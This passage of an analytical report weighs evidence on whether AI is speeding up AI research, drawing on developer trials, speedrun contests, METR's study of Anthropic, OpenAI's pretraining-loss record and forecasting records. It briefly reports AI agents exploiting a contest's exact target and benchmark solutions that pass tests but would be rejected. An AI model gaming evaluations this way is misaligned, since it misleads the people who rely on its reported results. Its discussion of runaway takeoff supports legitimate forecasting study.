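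In a trial by Becker and colleagues, experienced developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they used early-2025 AI models. The developers had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39 and 38 percent, respectively. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to experienced people working on large, familiar projects with strict standards. They warned that later models might well speed up the same developers. The models tested are now far out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them.

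METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks now took 18 percent less time with AI. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits' tasks took 4 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

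METR considers these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. People who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

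A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back some tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take ten hours each. AI cuts two of them to one hour each and doesn't help with the rest, so it saves 18 of the 100 hours. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a hint of this in METR's data. The overall speedup was 6 percent, but 12 percent on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

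METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem by giving everyone an AI and the same task. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes, or further trains, an existing model. Each used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

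This doesn't show how much either AI model helps a person compared with working unaided. But it may be more useful for the growth models, in which acceleration depends on how much each new AI model improves on the last. It measures only people's speed, however, and not total research effort.

### Anthropic's training-speed test

Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Data Science Dojo, a training company, reports a later score of 69.61 for Claude Mythos 5.

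This is a very large rise in under a year, but it doesn't make Mythos Preview 13 times as good as a researcher. A person could achieve the 4-times speedup in about a working day, and might get much further in several weeks. The score also depends on how inefficient the original code was. If 98 percent of the running time was avoidable, removing that time would make the code 50 times faster. The same skill might speed up a company's carefully tuned code by only a few percent.

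Further gains on this test also save less and less time. If the original code took 100 minutes, a 52-fold speedup cuts that to 1.9 minutes and a 70-fold speedup to 1.4, a difference of half a minute.

### Improving code that experts have already tuned

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia chips, is a harder test. Contributors cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under a minute and a half in March 2026. METR (2026) classified the 77 records from that period by originality. The contest's official history credits four to AI agents, each with a human partner, and METR judged none of the four to be a deep idea. One agent did find a setting that the program had silently failed to apply for months.

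Most of the human progress didn't come from deep ideas either. Shallow and moderate changes made training about 21 times faster, and deeper ones multiplied the speed by about another 1.5. An agent with only shallow and moderate ideas could therefore still be useful, though many of these changes in the speedrun applied methods that researchers elsewhere had worked hard to develop.

In July, METR (2026) had six models try to beat a record time of 85.56 seconds, giving each up to $10,000 for AI and chips over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 shortened the time by about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 by about 1 percent. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. After interviewing contributors, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, to shorten the time by 1 percent.

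METR used this estimate to calculate each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people start to get more for the money than the agent does. This horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the cost of human progress. If each 1 percent cost people $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400.

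An agent that beats people on a small budget won't necessarily do twice as well on twice the budget. It may stall, like the robot in the apple-picking model once it has picked every apple within reach. METR notes the same pattern in its own machine-learning tasks from 2024 and in PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark, where agents led on small budgets and people led on large ones. If people no longer caught up at any budget in any of the main kinds of AI research, AI would have automated that research by many definitions.

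The speedrun's maintainer considered roughly 70 percent of the agents' ideas good enough to accept but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Other ideas exploited the exact target, for example by stopping training as soon as the model first reached it. Agents also used far more computing power than people did. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of most agents' costs, partly because METR's set-up was inefficient. By contrast, one human contributor said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute".

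People needed roughly the same amount of labour for each 1 percent cut in training time as it fell from three minutes to one and a half. If that held for AI research in general, r, the returns to research, would be far above 1. METR doubts that it would hold over a wider range.

### Newer models on the speedrun

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, used a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes mainly to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Two agents ran about 10,000 training runs over two weeks in the spring. The better agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, reduced training to 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

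Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a larger test from August 2026, with 153 research runs by 18 models. The agents had no internet access and started from code that needed 3,290 steps. The human record by then was 2,600 steps. The table gives the best results for six of the models.

| Model | Steps needed | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
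| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and most models found similar ideas. The better models repeated borderline tests before deciding, and returned to rejected ideas when other changes might have made them useful. Weaker models often dropped an idea after a single bad result, or because their own code had crashed. The contest therefore tests some scientific judgement as well as programming.

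GPT-5.5 had also beaten the human baseline in the spring. Access to other people's entries probably helped it then, though it also had much longer to work. Even without internet access, a model can still use what it learned in training. METR notes that OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train their models on this contest, so the models could have recalled some of their apparent discoveries from training.

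### Do small-scale results hold for large models?

The speedrun model has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the most advanced models are vastly larger. Some discoveries do carry over to larger models, such as Muon, an optimizer that came out of the speedrun and was used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But Prime Intellect says it has no strong conviction that the methods its agents found would work on large models.

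Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

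Small tests can also miss methods that help only large models. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that new algorithms from 2012 to 2023 tended to help large models more than small ones. Suppose one method cuts training compute by 5 percent at every size, while another raises it by 5 percent for a small model but halves it for a large one. Researchers who test only small models will keep the first method and discard the second, even though it is much better for large models.

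How often this happens affects how much computing power automated researchers would need. Suppose AI proposes 1,000 ideas, a small test uses one unit of computing, and a large test uses 1,000. If small tests reliably narrow the list to ten, the whole search takes 11,000 units. If every idea needs a large test, it takes a million, about 90 times as much. Extra AI researchers wouldn't reduce that total unless they got better at choosing ideas.

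Muon's success and the safety method's failure don't show which outcome is more typical. A better experiment would test a hundred improvements that agents had found on small models, including unpromising ones, at several larger sizes. Without the unpromising ones, the experiment would miss methods that work only on large models.

### Many agents or a few

Anthropic's agents worked in parallel and shared their findings. But they were compared with two people, so the test doesn't show whether the team did better than a single agent would have with the same 800 hours.

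In a rough comparison from Prime Intellect's results, Kimi K3 closed 46 percent of the gap using ordinary coding software and 52 percent using Prime Agent, which lets a model build its own research tools and consult other agents. The consulting didn't always go smoothly. In one run, the main agent found unexpected changes to its code and suspected its helpers, one set of which had been told to analyse without changing files. The six-point difference is very weak evidence that teamwork helps, because the two set-ups differ in several ways and results vary a lot between runs.

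A simple statistical model supports Naam's doubt about the value of huge numbers of agents. Suppose agents attempt the same task independently, the quality of their results follows a bell curve, and we keep the best result. With 100 agents, the best result will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. With 10,000 agents, it will be about 3.9 standard deviations better. The extra 9,900 agents add about 1.4 standard deviations, less than the first 100 did.

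Agents that divide the work or learn from each other could do better than this, but they could also do worse, because copies of one model may all overlook the same idea. METR's speedrun tests point to diminishing returns from spending more on a single agent, because newer models gained roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. At that rate, a thousandfold larger budget brings only about ten such gains. To measure what teamwork adds, experimenters would need to keep the total budget fixed and vary the number of agents that share it.

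### Choosing problems and judging results

In most of these tests, people choose the problem and decide how to score the answer. AI can be excellent at such work and still be poor at deciding what to work on. When METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a more open-ended research task in June, the model made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise.

Anthropic has tried to test this kind of judgement. It found 129 points in real research sessions at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked different models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5's idea was judged better 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 percent.

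These figures don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people had gone wrong. The improvement between models is more informative because both were tested on the same situations, though a judge from the same family of models might share their preferences.

Automatic scoring can also make AI look better than it is. In SWE-bench, a standard programming benchmark, a model tries to fix a real bug and gets credit if the software then passes its tests. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions from recent agents.

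Even the long tests are short by the standards of research. Prime Intellect's runs lasted up to about eight days, while a research programme can last months and require people to abandon an approach or realise they have been measuring the wrong thing. A six-month test would be more realistic, but newer models might replace the one being tested before it ended.

### Tests that models have outgrown

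A model saturates a test when it scores so close to the maximum that the test can no longer measure improvement. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce the results of published papers, the success rate was about 20 percent in 2024, and models saturated the test fifteen months later. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's report on that model, says the model saturated all of Anthropic's task-based tests of automated research. METR tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

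Evaluators have had to look beyond their own tests for evidence. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee, and supplemented this with its own tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) also reports that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

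Saturated tests do little to help decide between fast and slow forecasts, because both predict the same result. Suppose a forecaster who expects a fast takeoff gives the next model a 99 percent chance of full marks on an old test, and one who expects a slow takeoff gives it 97 percent. Full marks would be only 1.02 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second, so that result should hardly change anyone's mind. The speed at which models saturated the test was better evidence, but everyone has already seen it.

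Harder tests leave more room for forecasters to disagree. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark that covers recursive self-improvement along with fields such as law and chip design, and the best model scored 12 percent overall. If a fast forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that a model will score above 50 percent within a year, and a slow forecaster gives 20 percent, then a score above 50 percent by then would triple the odds in favour of the fast forecast. The self-improvement score would be more relevant than the total.

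The speedrun also still leaves room for improvement. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, largely because it performed strongly on a constrained version of the contest. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. If fast forecasts are right, agents should soon outperform people on the full contest at any budget, with ideas that also work in large models. Slower forecasts will look more plausible if new agents keep making easy early gains and then running out of ideas.

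## What is observed inside AI companies and in public trends

Controlled tests cover small pieces of research under artificial conditions. To find out whether AI is speeding up the development of better models, researchers have to observe the companies that build them, but those companies keep most of the relevant data secret. Outsiders saw some of it in November 2026, when OpenAI published a record of how well its models had learned in training and METR reported on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic.

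### METR's study of Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff working inside Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They didn't test unreleased models, but they saw their scores and the dates when most employees could start using them. A model can help with research inside the company for months before the public hears of it.

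Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that can be graded. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The public evidence is a series of scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

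| Analysis | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9× |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5× to 2.8× |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4× |

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. This is a practical example of Brock's objection about unequal intervals. The order of the models isn't in doubt, but the estimated speedup, which ranges from 10 percent to nearly triple, depends partly on how far apart the index places them.

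METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

Mowshowitz points out that the scores of later internal models don't fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with the same rate of progress before and after, though someone looking only at released models could argue for one. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if the later trend is also 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. That would still be an acceleration, though smaller than METR's main estimate.

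METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the most important. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was then speeding up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate.

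Most of this came from AI helping people. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more of them. AI working alone couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though staff described "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it withheld information that could speed up its competitors. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

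METR had reasons both to be impartial and to favour Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work. But Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, and METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

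The redactions weaken some conclusions more than others. Public evidence partly supports the estimate of "around twice", since the public scores alone suggest a rate of about 1.9. But the 80 percent figure depends entirely on evidence readers can't see, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

Anthropic's own estimate was only a little lower. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company said in a public document in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but hadn't doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a speedup of just under two times, which it considered more likely too high than too low, while METR got 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed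 Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### How much of the work AI does

Companies also publish figures on AI's share of the work, which are usually much more dramatic than the change in the rate of progress. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its software. Tom's Hardware reports that on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor added about eight times as much code a day as in the years before 2025. Anthropic says this last figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

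METR's Thomas Kwa worked out what eight times as much code could mean for research. Kwa (2026) started from a simple formula:

U = M^β

Here M is the increase in code, β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the increase in what each researcher gets done. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is about 2.8.

Kwa found that the result hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work, such as planning experiments. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will move their time away from coding, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would have freed many hours for the other work. If code is a good substitute, they will code nearly all day, and a smaller speedup per hour is enough to explain the eightfold rise. Across a wide range of assumptions, U stays between about 2.75 and 3.07.

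The number of lines is less reliable than the formula. In METR's first developer trial, people wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code per task when they used AI. Kwa's estimate falls to about 2 after correcting for that and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code. Researchers may also write programs of little value that they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's best guess was about 2.5, and he noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

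Employees' own estimates are higher still, with the median Anthropic respondent to a March survey reporting a fourfold gain in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests reading that number strictly, to mean that the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and losing it but having employees who did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The essay calls a gain of that size very unlikely. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

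By October, in informal emoji polls on the office chat system, staff estimated an average gain of about twelvefold from the best internal model. METR treated the result as very loose evidence, which seems right because the developers in its first trial had badly misjudged their own speed.

### From doubled progress to researchers ten times faster

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study, thinks a roughly tenfold gain may still be right. Cotra reached this figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) by working backwards from the rate of progress, in three steps.

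1. **From overall progress to algorithms.** Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one doubling a year, or two in all. Twice the pace means four doublings. Compute still contributes one, so algorithms have to contribute three, which is three times as many as before. Cotra puts the factor at 2.5 to 3, and widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.
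2. **From algorithms to labour.** Cotra assumes that labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of labour times computing power. If AI adds only labour, labour has to grow by the square of the factor from the first step, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. **From the first months to today.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce grows at roughly its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold progress at the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks, the necessary gain may be about tenfold.

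Cotra compares a tenfold gain here to putting researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, since ten people get in one another's way.

She calls the figure very uncertain, and small changes to the starting point change it a lot. The table repeats the first two steps for other values, assuming that compute and algorithms used to contribute equally.

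| Overall progress, because of AI | Algorithms must advance | Researchers must be sped up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× as fast | 1.6× as fast | 2.6× |
| 1.7× as fast | 2.4× as fast | 5.8× |
| 2× as fast | 3× as fast | 9× |
| 3× as fast | 5× as fast | 25× |

The values that METR said wouldn't surprise it therefore give a range of 2.6 to 25 times. For the same doubling of progress, Kwa estimated that researchers would need to be about 3.5 times as fast, which is lower than Cotra's estimate. He used a formula by Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour slightly more weight than compute. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from Cotra's first and third steps, which Kwa's calculation leaves out.

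The second step also assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing compute. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, as in the most pessimistic row of the earlier table on labour and chips, no amount of labour could make algorithms advance three times as fast. If so, either something besides AI labour sped Anthropic up or the speedup is smaller than it looks.

The same calculation can also start from researcher speed. If AI makes researchers only three times as fast, algorithms should advance about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress should be about 1.4 times as fast. That is also within METR's range. The twelvefold gain that staff reported agrees well with Cotra's answer, but emoji polls can't settle whether to trust the estimate of researcher speed or the estimate of overall progress.

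Even a tenfold gain in labour doesn't prove that the process sustains itself. dprkay reads METR's trend line as showing that AECI scores now rise by about 29 points a year. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that each 4.5 points on Epoch's index corresponds to one doubling of efficiency. If AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, uses the same scale and r is 1, a self-sustaining loop would have needed about 6.4 doublings of research effort to gain those 29 points. A tenfold gain in labour is 3.3 doublings, which is roughly half of the required amount, or only a quarter if experiments count as much as labour. However, the average could hide a much stronger effect in the most recent months.

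### OpenAI's pretraining record

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, is key to understanding the rest, because later methods mostly use what the model learned there. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives OpenAI's record going back to GPT-3.5 and proposes the measure as a shared yardstick for AI companies.

The measure is log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in a text, then averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities to get the log-perplexity, which would be zero for a perfect predictor.

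The levels below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The middle column converts each level into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
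| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | "Further transformative capabilities", which it expects |

METR fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of the 13 models in the record. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the older rate and about five months at the newer one.

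This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are getting better seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. Most of the improvement in those years came from reinforcement learning and the reasoning it taught the models, and the loss doesn't measure either of them.

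The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's loss broke with its earlier trend while two capability indices, one of them Epoch's, did not. METR tentatively suggests the gap arose because models differ in how much they gain from producing more output, such as longer reasoning.

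The measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI tested the models on a small set of its own code. It also changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for that. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against the computing power used in training, which would help to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power.

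There may also be an ordinary explanation for the sudden fall. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, OpenAI fixed a problem, applied its accumulated ideas and used computing power it already had, which it couldn't do again without building up another backlog. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, but doesn't claim to know that it happened.

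In December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and objected to using loss to set a common limit on AI development. He argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable because it leaves out reinforcement learning. He also thought that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning and that they could easily game the measure. For example, a company could stay within the limit by training on less text that resembles the test.

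Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found some support for the first objection. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, scores on Epoch's index rose over time even when perplexity stayed the same, at 52 percent of the rate for the best such models overall. So roughly half of the progress came from something that perplexity doesn't capture, though the most advanced closed models may differ.

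Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool. But forecasting the loss is different from forecasting what a model with that loss can do. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. A reader could not infer the difference between GPT-4 and a model that does original mathematics from a step from 40 to 47 percent. A sceptic can fairly cite predictions of abilities as an example of what a theory of intelligence would provide.

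### Time horizons and counts of discoveries

METR's time horizons come closer to measuring useful work because their unit is the time a task takes skilled people. *METR Time Horizons* describes a 2026 update in which METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. Horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and, according to the update, about tenfold a year more recently. According to the post, growth will probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute spending and can no longer expand so quickly.

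The newest models have made that prediction hard to test. To find a 50 percent horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time. If the longest tasks take people 30 hours and a model completes nearly all of them, its horizon could be 60 hours or 600. For this reason, METR couldn't set an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5. Longer tasks would help, but somebody has to write them, pay skilled people to spend weeks on each, and grade results that may have no single right answer.

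Until METR has such tasks, time horizons are good evidence that progress was fast until early 2026 but poor evidence of what has happened since.

Discoveries don't run out in the same way. In August 2026 METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush studied public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped up discovery. These records improve on company data because anyone can inspect them and because people wanted the results for their own sake.

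These counts are harder to interpret than they look. If twice as many people search for security flaws after hearing that AI is good at finding them, the count will rise even if AI makes each search no more productive. A count may also give a minor result the same weight as a major one. Counts also lag behind ability, because researchers have to get a model and put it to work before any results are recorded. The study came out before the Navier–Stokes proof and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a series that ended in August would miss the most striking evidence in mathematics.

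### A runaway process or a one-off gain

Observing these changes did not require a theory of general intelligence. METR compared a company's progress with its earlier progress, much as engineers compared steam engines. This counts against the strong version of the doubt argument, which holds that nobody can make well-founded claims about the pace of AI without such a theory. But the evidence for faster progress at Anthropic covers about a year and mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is much stronger support for the claim that AI speeds up AI research than for a forecast of superintelligence.

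People who see the start of a runaway process point out that the acceleration came as AI took over more of the work. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next twelve months, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Cotra argues that if AI speeds up researchers, who then build better AI, the gains will compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

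Others see a one-time gain at each company. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread that began in 2024), notes that OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. The rise in Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. Anthropic may instead have adopted large-scale training in reasoning a year later than OpenAI.

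*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggested another temporary cause. Mythos seems to belong to a new class of models larger than any Anthropic had trained before, so some of the jump could fade as compute growth returned to its trend. METR is confident that training compute didn't drive the acceleration, which counts against this explanation, as do the internal models that came afterwards. This evidence doesn't count against nostalgebraist's explanation, which predicts a lasting change in slope.

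Tom Davidson, whose estimates of takeoff speed the debate often cites, takes a position between the two camps. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links and asks what the Anthropic study reveals about each:

- **Better AI provides more research labour.** This link looks much stronger than he had thought, because the amount of labour grew so quickly.
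- **More labour provides more total research effort.** Here he changed his mind only slightly. The study counts against the view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in compute, but compute could still cap the speedup at several times today's pace.
- **More effort provides better AI.** This link looks a bit stronger, because some of the extra progress seems to have come more easily than expected.

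Davidson adds that a sceptic can't dismiss all three at once. If progress has become faster, and hiring and experiment compute haven't grown unusually fast, at least one of the links must be stronger than people believed. Someone who doubts that AI did much of the work should conclude that each unit of research produces more progress, which also makes an explosion more likely. He considers the evidence for accelerating progress real but far from overwhelming, and thinks the question is still open.

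nostalgebraist's explanation offers a way around this dilemma, since a new training method can raise the rate of progress for a while without making any link permanently stronger. The disagreement is then about what happens next, and the index can help to settle it. Scores were rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year after it. The table shows how much they would rise from now on if the pace fell back, if it held steady, and if it doubled again over the course of a year.

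| Pace of progress | Gain after 6 months | Gain after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to the earlier rate | 8 points | 15 points |
| Stays at the current rate | 14.5 points | 29 points |
| Doubles over the year | 17 points | 42 points |

A return to the old rate would show up within six months. Telling a steady pace from a runaway one would take longer, because the two would differ by less than three points after six months. For comparison, dprkay found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points in METR's data between what appear to be two versions of the same model. After a year, the steady and runaway paces would differ by about 13 points, if the benchmarks behind the index could still measure the difference.

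## What forecasters and surveys of experts say

Forecasters have made predictions about AI with specific dates for years, without an agreed theory of intelligence. Most forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve. If their predictions had been accurate, that would have been evidence against the doubt argument's premise that a good forecast needs such a theory.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

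In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, held a tournament on long-term risks. The participants included superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, who gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. AI did so in July 2025.

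One miss like this proves little, since events that deserve a 2.3 percent chance happen about one time in 43. But other forecasts missed in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. He took many of the predictions from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and the public. He had joined the panel in August 2025.

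| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
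| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most, so the typical forecaster was further off. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as the progress they expected within six months took between six and eighteen. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have much effect on employment or economic output.

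This ranking covers a single period of unusually fast progress, when anyone who habitually predicts fast progress would have ranked well. It can't show whether company leaders did well because they knew more or because they are always optimistic.

Todd's explanation of his own errors is more directly relevant to the doubt argument. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes, which didn't require a theory of intelligence.

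His miss on mathematics, by contrast, involved a belief about what intelligence consists of, which a good theory could have corrected. He had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a famous open problem by December 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

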